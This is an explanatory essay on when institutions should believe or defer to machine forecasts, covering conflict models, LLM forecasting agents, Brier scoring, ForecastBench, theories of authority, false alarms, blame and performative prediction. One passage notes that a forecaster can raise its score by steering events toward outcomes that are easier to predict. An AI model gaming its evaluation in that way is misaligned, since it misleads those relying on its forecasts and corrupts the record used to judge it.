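# When AI forecasts better than people: why institutions believe, discount or defer to machine predictions

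## What a machine forecast is, how it is scored and what authority means

A machine forecast is a probability or a quantity for a future event that a statistical model or an AI system produces without a person setting the final number. Institutions that use such forecasts usually also employ professional forecasters, who sometimes disagree with the machine. Suppose a foreign ministry has an embassy in a country that has been at peace for twenty years. The ministry's model, which has a better record than its staff, gives a 30% chance of civil war there within a year, while the staff say 5%. If sending the diplomats' families home now would do a tenth as much harm as having them there when a war broke out, the ministry should send them home at any probability above 10%. The two forecasts therefore support different choices, and the minister has to decide which to use. Nobody can check the answer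 until the year is over, and even then one outcome is little evidence of which forecast was better.

### Two kinds of machine forecast

A statistical model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns a fixed list of measurements into a number. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes one that covers more than 170 countries. It uses monthly counts of deaths in organised violence and more than five million news articles. An algorithm reduces the articles to 15 topics, each a cluster of words that tend to occur together, and calculates each topic's monthly share of each country's news. Those shares and the country's history of violence go into a "random forest", a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether there has been violence lately or whether much of the news is about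 conflict, fitted to a different random part of the past data. The forest combines the trees' results into a conflict risk for the next 3 or 12 months, and the researchers rerun it every month.

Past violence is such a strong predictor that a model can score well simply by predicting war where there has recently been war. Countries with no recent violence, like the one in the example, are harder to forecast, and this is where news topics improve the forecasts most. The model covers only political violence within countries. It does not forecast whether one country will invade another, so a ministry would have no track record to justify trusting it on that question.

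An AI forecaster is a system built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that researches a question and returns a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) uses a real estate example to explain why such a system is useful. A company can estimate a property's value next year from similar properties and recent prices. If a newspaper then reports that the foundation of a nearby building is shifting and the building has begun to tilt, anyone who reads this would lower the estimate, but the news is hard to turn into something a price model can use.

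The investment firm Bridgewater's forecasting system starts with several AI agents that research the question independently. Each agent chooses its next search based on what the last one found, then produces a probability. The system uses several agents because single runs are unstable. One agent might miss a key article, while another uses the wrong base rate, meaning how often such events happen in comparable cases. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them and produces one combined probability. Finally, a statistical correction moves that probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give forecasts too close to it. They may return 60%, for example, when the right answer is 85%.

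To a user, a machine forecasting system looks like a slow chatbot. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a commercial system called FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost eight dollars. FutureSearch returned 7%, with 212 sources and a written argument that more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine research have failed, and few people would keep using a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. A rival system returned 8.8%. A human superforecaster, a person whose past predictions in forecasting tournaments were among the most accurate, said 5 to 10%.

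An AI forecaster supplies an argument, whereas a random forest supplies a number and a list of inputs. Staff may find the argument easier to engage with, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, remarks that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. Telling a good forecaster from a fluent one requires scoring their forecasts against what happened.

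### The Brier score, calibration and resolution

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. If war comes, the model's 30% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and the staff's 5% scores 0.9025. If there is no war that year, the model scores 0.09 and the staff 0.0025. Even if the model's forecast is exactly right, the staff will probably score better on this one question, because there is a 70% chance of no war.

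Over many questions the better probability wins. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is zero when f equals p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper". When the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 5% scores about 0.27.

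That average mixes two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the countries to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of war, about three in ten should go to war. Resolution is how well the forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not. Suppose four countries out of twenty go to war in a year, and three forecasters have each covered all twenty.

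| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for every country | perfect | none | 0.16 |
| B | 40% for ten countries, among them the four that go to war; 0% for the rest | perfect | good | 0.12 |
| C | 80% for the same ten countries; 0% for the rest | poor | same as B | 0.20 |

C picks out the dangerous countries exactly as well as B does but scores worse than A, who knew only the base rate. Whether C's overconfidence does harm depends on the decision. A minister who evacuates when the risk is above 10% would do the same with either B's or C's forecasts. A minister with a 50% threshold would empty ten embassies on C's advice, six of them unnecessarily, and none on B's. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, make the general point that people need accurate probabilities whenever they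 have to set the risk of an event against the cost of acting. They therefore measure calibration separately, sorting the forecasts into ten bins from lowest to highest and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened.

All this is simplest when the forecaster faces the same kind of event repeatedly. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the standard ways of splitting a Brier score into such parts do not easily apply to questions that span many topics and time horizons. A foreign ministry's questions mostly vary in this way.

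### The ForecastBench index

ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts people and AI systems on one scale. It draws some of its questions from prediction markets and, as Epoch AI describes, generates others automatically from databases. Its headline number is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced because hardly anyone can say whether a Brier score of 0.086 is impressive. The index takes the square root of the score, to undo the squaring, and turns the scale round so that higher is better:

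Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Someone who answers 50% every time has a Brier score of 0.25. The square root is 0.5, so the index is 50. A perfect forecaster scores 100. Suppose someone gives 68.9% to everything that then happens and 31.1% to everything that does not. Each forecast misses by 0.311, so the Brier score is 0.311², or about 0.097, and the index is 68.9. In October 2026, Harford reported index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people.

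The index is easy to misread as a percentage of right answers. A forecaster who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that did not would be on the right side every time but score only 51. After publication, readers also pointed out to Kučinskas and colleagues that, on a single question, a forecaster can expect a higher score by answering 0% or 100% than by giving an honest probability. This distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

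A more serious worry is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and today's AI systems answer different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score on that question, then adding back the average difficulty (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). The comparison between people and machines therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are.

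### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who coined the word "superforecaster", began by studying experts. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about basic features of the cold war, so he collected predictions from them that could later be checked. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that specialists did little better than chance and no better than dilettantes, while statistical models outperformed the people in his sample. But after 2010 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament in which some amateurs did remarkably well. Later studies found that the best human forecasters could beat statistical models too. According to a report by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) on a panel with Tetlock, superforecasters stand out more for their habits than for inside knowledge: they think in probabilities,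 revise them when evidence arrives and commit to specific numbers.

The findings against experts have become exaggerated as people repeat them. One popular claim is that the best amateurs beat CIA analysts by 30%. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) traced it to an unpublished study that pooled the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. When both groups' forecasts were pooled the same way, the amateurs' advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant, which gives a ministry little reason to ignore its desk officers.

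Tetlock's remarks on incentives may matter more here. He told the Harvard panel that high-status forecasters have little reason to give numbers, because at best they can tie and more often they risk their standing. Instead, they use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Staff who write down a number like 5% are already unusual, and without such numbers the ministry could not know that its model had the better record.

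### Being believed and being followed

A forecaster has epistemic authority when people believe a forecast because they think the forecaster knows better. It has decision authority when the forecast settles or triggers what is done. Either can exist without the other. The minister may believe the 30% and still leave the families where they are, because an evacuation would humiliate an ally. Or a ministry rule may release evacuation money whenever the model's forecast passes 25%, even if nobody there believes it. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke on the same panel as Tetlock, wants to keep the two apart: "I want predictive capability to take me up to the point of decision". After that point, she wants a responsible human being.

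The best-known account of when to follow an authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. He answers that an authority is justified if following it, rather than judging for yourself, brings your actions closer to what the reasons that already apply to you require. Its directive then replaces your own weighing of those reasons instead of being added to them. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani examines a further condition in Raz's account, that people must be able to know the authority is legitimate. A record of scored forecasts goes some way towards meeting this condition, but only if it is public.

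Raz's test is about action, though, and a forecasting score measures only part of what a decision to act depends on. A model may be better than people at predicting whether war will come but unable to assess how much harm insulting an ally would do. It can therefore make the more accurate forecast every time and still fail Raz's test for deciding on an evacuation.

Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, reviewed by Baril under the same title, extended the account from action to belief. On her view, someone is an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that believing what they believe is more likely to give you beliefs that survive your own reflection than working the matter out yourself. Their belief then replaces your other reasons on the question. She counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities in this sense, so a forecasting model could qualify. If it does,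 the staff should replace their 5% with the model's 30% rather than compromise on 15%.

The demand that an expert's word replace all your own reasons seems too strong, as the philosopher Jennifer Lackey has argued. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you would have no grounds left for rejecting the advice. Lackey prefers to give an expert's word heavy weight alongside everything else you know. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a narrower form of replacement. An expert has normally considered your evidence already, so adding it again counts it twice and moves you away from the better judgement. On this view, you may still use evidence from outside the expert's field, such as what other experts think, and evidence you have reason to believe the expert lacks.

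That last exception could mean the rule doesn't apply to the ministry. Grundmann has in mind a layperson whose evidence the expert already has. The desk officers have read cables and talked to generals, while the model uses news articles and death counts. The officers have a reason not to defer to the model if their private information really improves their forecasts, which should be judged by their forecasting record rather than their confidence.

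People can also dismiss an expert's judgment by deciding that the question falls outside the expert's field, and they can do this too readily. Alexander, who thinks the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best human ones, asked two of them for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow AI development, a cause his own movement has funded. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where such systems forecast well, but admitted that he was rejecting them the first time they really challenged his worldview.

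The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt mechanical rules when outsiders attack their judgement and they are too weak to defend it. The accuracy of the rules has little to do with his explanation. The US Army Corps of Engineers turned cost-benefit analysis into a strict routine in the middle of the twentieth century, under pressure from railways, power companies and rival agencies. French state engineers, whose standing was secure, also calculated a great deal but kept their discretion. If Porter is right, a confident ministry may ignore an excellent model for years, while a discredited ministry may bind itself to a mediocre one because the minister can cite the number when a parliamentary committee asks who made the decision.

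People may give a forecaster more or less authority than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for giving a machine forecast less weight than its accuracy warrants, and "automation bias" for following a machine's output without the checking that would have shown it was wrong. A minister who has one forecast from a model and another from staff could make either error. Always going with the model guards against algorithm aversion but makes automation bias more likely, while giving staff the last word has the opposite effect.

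## Theory: when it is reasonable to discount the more accurate forecaster

A minister can sometimes have good reason, rather than algorithm aversion, for setting aside a more accurate model's forecast. A good average record doesn't determine how much weight a particular forecast deserves, and officials who ignore models often give reasons worth checking. They may say that most of the model's alarms are false, that nobody has seen it work in a crisis, that the staff have information the model lacks, or that publishing the forecast would change the outcome. Simple calculations support some of these reasons better than others.

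### Rare events and false alarms

Wars are rare, so most alarms from even a good model will be false. Suppose a ministry follows 100 countries for ten years, which makes 1,000 country-years, and wars break out in 20 of them. Its model flags 16 of those 20 (80%) and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 peaceful country-years (5%). (These figures are illustrative.) War follows only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25%. For an official who has seen five alarms, the chance that all five were false is about one in four.

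That official would be wrong to conclude that the model is worthless. Suppose preventive measures cost 1 unit and halve the loss from a war, from 20 units to 10. Acting saves 10 units if war comes and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected saving exceeds the cost when the chance of war is above 10%. At 25%, the measures save an average of 2.5 units for each unit spent.

| Policy over 1,000 country-years | Cost of measures | Loss from wars | Total | Years called correctly |
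|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 400 | 400 | 98% |
| Act on every alarm | 65 | 240 | 305 | 95% |
| Act everywhere, every year | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 2% |

Never acting is right more often than following the model, but it leads to losses that are 95 units higher. Anyone who judges forecasters only by how many calls they get right will therefore prefer the staff who never issue a warning.

Enough false alarms would justify the complaint about them. With 144 instead of 49, acting on the alarms would only break even, so a model that wrongly flags more than about 15% of peaceful years isn't worth acting on at these costs. The effectiveness of the measures matters as much as the accuracy of the model. If the measures prevented a fifth of the loss instead of half, acting would save 4 units when war came. The probability of war needed to justify acting would then rise to 25%, and the probability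 after one of the same alarms would fall just short of that. False alarms can also do more harm as they accumulate, since families who have packed up for nothing three times may refuse the fourth time.

An alarm also gives less information than a probability. Among the 65, some countries may be at 60% and others at 8%. A ministry can leave the 8% countries alone if it sees the probabilities, but has to treat all 65 alike if it sees only the alarms.

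### How long a record must be

Suppose that for a certain kind of case the model always says 30%, the staff always say 10%, and the true chance is 30%. Each time the event happens, it counts in the model's favour by a factor of 0.3/0.1, or 3, because the model gave it three times the probability. Each time the event fails to happen, it counts for the staff, but only slightly: the factor is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In 20 independent cases the event should happen about 6 times, and the evidence then favours the model by

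3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴ ≈ 22 to 1

The general method is to take logarithms, so that the factors add up instead of multiplying. The average gain per case is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes between 19 and 20 cases at 0.154 per case.

That is the average, and the result can easily differ by chance. In 20 cases there is a 42% chance of fewer than six events, which leaves the evidence short of 20 to 1. There is an 11% chance of three or fewer, in which case the record favours the staff even though their forecast is less accurate. Rarer events require many more cases, almost 230 by the same calculation if the true chance is 3% and the forecasters say 3% and 1%. The cases must also be independent. Three neighbouring countries drawn into the same conflict provide less evidence than three independent cases. People may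 also not start from even odds. A minister who began by thinking the staff ten times as likely to be right as the model would, after evidence of 20 to 1 for the model, favour it by only 2 to 1.

So a minister who remains doubtful after two or three successes is reasoning correctly. Real contests take a long time to show who forecasts better for the same reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Testing many forecasters at once means that even stronger evidence is needed, because some will look good by chance. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the prediction-market questions in ForecastBench, where forecasters see the current market price.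 The contest had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and after allowing for that number, Dominus found none that had demonstrably beaten the price.

AI forecasters can build a track record faster than people because they can answer hundreds of questions on topics such as elections and prices. But skill on those questions may not carry over to a crisis. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a kind of problem on which more capable language models forecast worse. They generated 50 artificial epidemics and showed the models the first 60 steps of each, while cases were still growing exponentially. They then asked for the range of likely values up to 210 steps ahead. In each epidemic, a public-health measure later brought cases down. The more capable a model was on standard AI tests, the worse its forecasts were, with a rank correlation of −0.62. On series that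 grew in a straight line before a similar crash, the more capable models did better (+0.61).

The stronger models identified the exponential growth and extrapolated it, so the top of their range was much too high. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on Covid-19, American house prices up to the end of 2005 and twelve hyperinflations. In one answer about Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but still extrapolated the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

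The usual contests would not reveal this failure. When Merrill and colleagues reduced the same forecasts to yes-or-no questions about a single threshold, the more capable models again did better. A yes-or-no score doesn't measure how far above the threshold a forecast went. That may not matter to a minister deciding whether to evacuate, but it matters a great deal to a health ministry ordering hospital beds. The result is limited, since the models mostly received unlabelled numbers and no news. Telling them that the series was Covid-19 in a named country reversed the pattern, but naming the hyperinflations made no difference. The problem never appeared with influenza, which grows less explosively.

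Simulations can produce crises faster than history does. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) have language models forecast games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, collect taxes and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, and the researchers run the game forward to score the answers. The models estimated a level that each civilisation's treasury should have had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the longest-range forecasts, the treasury fell below that level about half the time.

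For these reasons, a minister could reasonably trust the model less in a crisis than its general record would justify. That doesn't justify trusting the staff more, since they have also seen few crises and may never have written down a probability for one. If neither has a relevant record, it is sensible to move both forecasts towards the base rate.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that justifies overruling a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely reject the prediction. The broken leg is a good reason because it is beyond dispute, it strongly affects whether he goes out, and the formula doesn't include it. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have such clear grounds for overruling a valid formula.

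Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, accepted that a clinician who spots a rare fact the formula leaves out may beat the formula. But they found that clinicians' judgments were more accurate overall when they kept to the formula. They wrote that "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

When real exceptions are rare, most of the exceptions people see can be false alarms, just as most of a model's warnings can be. Suppose a formula is right in 90% of ordinary cases and always wrong about people with broken legs, who make up 10 of 1,000 cases. A clinician notices all ten but also mistakenly sees an exception in a tenth of the other 990 cases, and reverses the formula's prediction each time. Only 10 of the 109 reversals involve a real broken leg, and the formula would have been right in about 89 of the other 99. Although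 the clinician catches every broken leg, the number of correct predictions falls from 891 to about 822.

People who know a case well can easily see too many exceptions, because every case has details that the model leaves out and most of them look relevant. In a foreign ministry, a desk officer who learns that several generals have quietly moved their families abroad may have found a real exception. A feeling that the president would never risk a war probably isn't one, because the model's past cases include plenty of presidents who looked unlikely to risk a war, and some of them did.

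An AI forecaster that reads hundreds of news articles will already have found most of the broken legs that are public, so the ones it misses will mostly be private. A random forest has no input for the generals' families, but an officer can add that fact to an AI forecaster's question and ask for a new probability. If the probability barely changes, the fact may matter less than the officer thought, or the system may be bad at using it. The officer can't run this check when the fact is secret and the forecaster belongs to an outside company, which is when the officer's knowledge is most likely to be useful.

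### Blame for false alarms and missed wars

Fear of blame can keep an official from acting even on a forecast the official believes. Suppose critics will attach an amount of blame F to an official who acts when no war comes, and M to one who does nothing before a war. With a chance of war p, acting brings expected blame of (1 − p)F, and waiting brings pM. An official who cares only about blame will act when

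p > F / (F + M)

The public's threshold comes from the same formula, with actual losses in place of blame. Taking a measure when no war comes wastes 1 unit. Failing to act before a war loses 9, because the measure would have saved 10 and used 1. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 9), the same 10% as before. Officials share this threshold if critics blame them nine times as much for failing to act before a war as for a false alarm.

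An official who is blamed equally for false alarms and missed wars will act only when the chance of war is above 50%. If a false alarm brings three times as much blame, because evacuations are expensive and visible while missed wars look like bad luck, the threshold rises to 75%. Either official will ignore an alarm that is right 25% of the time, even though acting on it would be better for the public. An outsider would probably attribute this to distrust of the model and might recommend explaining the model better, but that wouldn't change either official's decision.

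Lopsided blame can also make officials too obedient to forecasts. An official who expects 99 times as much blame for a missed war as for a false alarm will want to act whenever the probability of war is above 1%. The base rate in the example is 2%, so without a forecast this official would want to act in every country every year.

Keeping a model's forecast on file also changes the blame. An official who followed the model can point to the forecast afterwards, which lowers F, while one who ignored it will have to explain why to an inquiry, which raises M. If a recorded alarm changed the blame from three-to-one against false alarms to three-to-one against missed wars, the official's threshold would fall from 75% to 25%, even if nobody's beliefs about the model changed. Because the forecast would be kept on file, a cautious official also has a reason not to ask for one.

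Real officials care about more than blame, and an ambassador who has met the families will care about their safety for its own sake. But to the extent that blame drives the decision, a more accurate model won't correct it.

### Forecasts that change the event

The argument so far assumes that forecasts of war don't change its probability. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable in which a prediction causes what it predicts. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent, rush to withdraw their money and ruin it. Merton pointed out that bad forecasters can then seem right, because "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". He thought two nations could cause a war in the same way, if each believed war was inevitable and armed against the other. He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", which changes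 people's behaviour so that it doesn't come true.

When a forecast comes true, the record doesn't show whether the forecast caused the outcome. Biggs (2011) observes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that some banks fail because they really were insolvent. Economic historians try to distinguish these failures from self-fulfilling ones by asking whether a bank's earlier accounts and outside economic shocks would have predicted its failure. If not, a self-fulfilling run is plausible.

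The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in work on election forecasts the same year, replied that a published forecast can still be correct after people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of their argument. Let q be the published probability and R(q) the true chance once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if R(q) = q. Suppose R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump. Because R(q) is a probability, it can't be below q when q = 0 or above q when q = 1, so the two must be equal for some q from 0 to 1.

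Suppose the true chance of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.6q, where q is the chance depositors expect. If they expect no run, the true chance is 10%. Publishing a forecast of 10% frightens some depositors and raises the true chance to 16%, so the forecast is too low. The forecast that remains correct after it is published solves q = 0.1 + 0.6q, which gives 25%.

A government may work harder to prevent a danger when the forecast is more alarming. If the published forecast is q and the true chance is 0.4 − 0.6q, publishing 40% lowers the chance to 16%, and the forecast looks much too high. Solving q = 0.4 − 0.6q gives 25%, the forecast that remains accurate after the government responds to it.

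A scorer who saw only the forecasts and outcomes could not tell these two cases apart, but publishing 25% raised the chance of a bank run from 10% to 25% and lowered the chance of the other disaster from 40% to 25%. Publishing 0% would have been better for the bank, although that forecast would be false because the chance of a run would still be 10%. The forecaster would even get a better expected Brier score, 0.10 against 0.19 for the consistent forecast, because rare events are easier to forecast than common ones.

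In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence the outcome being predicted. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces. The 25% forecasts are stable in this sense. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast stability with performative optimality, which means having the lowest error of any model after people have reacted to it. The false 0% for the bank comes closer to being optimal. A forecaster can improve its score, and so its ranking, either by learning how the world works or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

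Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeatedly refitting a model leads to a stable one. Roughly, people must not react too strongly to the forecast. In the bank example, a regulator who publishes a forecast of 10% sees runs at 16% of such banks. The next year she publishes 16% and sees 19.6%, and the forecast keeps rising towards 25%.

This fails when the response changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government does nothing about forecasts below 30% and takes strong measures at 30% or more, cutting the chance of war from 40% to 10%. No published forecast can be correct, because the true chance is 40% after any forecast below 30% and 10% after any forecast of 30% or more. If the model were refitted every year, its forecasts would alternate between 40% and 10% indefinitely, with the government acting one year and relaxing the next. Real institutions do use fixed thresholds, so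 this problem can arise in practice.

Economists disagree about how often a correct public forecast exists. Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) argued that at least one exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct one may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. Even if a correct forecast exists, that is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react.

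In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) showed that a forecaster can get around jumps by choosing its forecasts partly at random, and can learn to do so from experience. For the government above, the forecaster could publish exactly 30% one time in three and just below 30% otherwise. War would follow 10% of the first group and 40% of the rest, which averages 30%, so the forecasts would pass any calibration test that lumped them together. They would also be useless, because the government would be protecting a third of the countries by lottery. Perdomo warns that forecasts can be calibrated in this way and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

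In this example, the most useful forecast for the government is the chance of war if it does nothing, which is 40%. The government acts on each warning, and war then follows only one in ten. The warnings get an average Brier score of 0.18. A rival who forecasts 10% for the same countries gets 0.09 and appears twice as good. But if the government relied on the rival, it would stop acting, and war would follow in four cases out of ten. A warning that leads the government to prevent a war therefore looks like a mistake, and critics who count false alarms will include some of these successes.

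When a ministry acts on a model's warnings and prevents what they predicted, the model's record gets worse even though the model hasn't. If everyone ignores the forecasts, they change nothing, and the record is a fair measure of accuracy. A model refitted on data from after the ministry began acting may treat the old danger signs as harmless. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example. Doctors want to know a patient's risk of a condition so that they can prevent it, and when they succeed, the forecast looks wrong in the data. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates what would happen without the decision aid from what happens once people use it. To judge its warnings fairly, a ministry needs to record whether anyone acted on them and estimate what would have happened without that action.

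### Conditional and causal forecasts

A minister who knows only the probability of war doesn't know what acting would achieve. Suppose two countries each have a 30% chance of war, and sending a mediator would reduce it to 10% in the first but make no difference in the second. If war would mean a loss of 20 units, the mediator is worth up to 4 units in the first country and nothing in the second. In a third country the chance is only 8%, but a mediator would cut it to 1%, which is worth 1.4 units. If a mediator costs 1 unit, the ministry should send one to the third country but not the second, even though only the second is above the 10% threshold. That threshold is based on the assumption that the measures work equally well everywhere.

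A minister deciding whether to send a mediator needs a causal forecast of what would happen if the ministry sent one to the country as it now stands. Two conditional forecasts, one if the ministry sends a mediator and one if it doesn't, can mislead badly. Ministries send mediators to countries that are already in trouble, so a good forecaster should expect more wars where there are mediators. Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(war | mediator) and the causal forecast as P(war | do(mediator)), where "do" means that someone sets the condition from outside.

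A conditional forecast can be defensible and still be dangerous as advice. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports two such forecasts from Claude Opus 5. The model put the chance of an AI-caused disaster costing more than a billion dollars at 62% if Congress paused the training of the most advanced AI systems by the end of 2026, and at 8% if it did not. The model's explanation was that a pause had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and that if one did pass, some terrible shock had probably forced it through. A senator who took the numbers to show the effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that it would make disaster almost eight times as likely.

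FutureSearch sells a version meant for decisions. It instructs its forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to choose, and to forecast the result of each option separately, including how others will react. The company thinks this works when one identifiable decision-maker supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily undo the choice. Grant decisions fit these conditions well, but a foreign ministry's choices often don't, since several departments share the decision and may reverse it within weeks. FutureSearch bases the method on practice rather than theory, and its account includes no test of whether the causal forecasts are accurate.

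*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes another approach, suggested by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. An AI system can forecast every combination of the facts that might matter, such as whether the country is already in recession, and then compare combinations that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. The comparison still depends on listing the right facts. If the mediators went where secret intelligence showed that a coup was being prepared, and the list left out that intelligence, the answer will be wrong.

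The evidence on whether AI forecasters can do any of this is thin. In ForecastBench (2025), half of the 1,000 questions in each round for language models paired two events and asked for the probability of all four combinations. A conditional forecast can be calculated from these answers by dividing the probability that both events happen by the probability that the condition happens. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as if they had partly misunderstood the task. In November 2026 the institute's researchers believed that AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. They would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person, and expected a proper benchmark within a few months.

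Causal forecasts are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened without the mediator. To get around this, Lee and colleagues use the game Freeciv, where they can copy a saved game, change one thing, run the altered copy forward and score the forecasts against the result. In the pilot tests, they either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. For each of nine language models, forecasts were closer to the altered game's outcome when the model was given the change, though the average gains were small (0.013 to 0.062).

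A control test suggests that the models were responding to the change itself, not just to the word "if". Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the plain questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, worse than if it had answered 50% to every question.

Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations. The game has fixed rules and its computer players follow simple programs, so a model that does well may still fail against a government that adapts. The tests also don't yet have a useful human standard. Ten people tried 24 ordinary forecasting questions about the game, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. A foreign ministry may therefore have good evidence that its model beats its staff at estimating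 the chance of war, but almost no evidence about which better predicts what a mediator would change.

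## Contests between AI systems and expert human forecasters

Psychologists were comparing formulas with professionals decades before language models existed. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as who would break parole. The formulas did about as well or better in all but one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the studies were counted, formulas clearly outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of them, the reverse was true in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close. Experienced clinicians fared no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview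 material.

In a 1996 article, Grove and Meehl examined the eight studies in which clinicians outperformed the formula. They suspected that this was luck, helped by the extra information the clinicians usually had.

Formulas like these need similar past cases, so they are little help in predicting whether a particular ceasefire will hold. People made nearly all forecasts on such questions until AI forecasters arrived, and the two have competed for only a few years.

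### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half come from databases (dataset questions) and half from prediction platforms (market questions). On the market questions, forecasters see the crowd's probability, usually called the price, from ten days before their forecasts are due.

For market questions, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market's squared error on the due date. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market's error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has an error of 0.01 and, after subtracting the market's error, an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market price, and zero means they matched it.

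ForecastBench's human score is based on the median forecast of thirty-nine superforecasters, who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, according to Dominus, that score covered 521 dataset questions and only 57 market questions. The overall score weights the two sets equally, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

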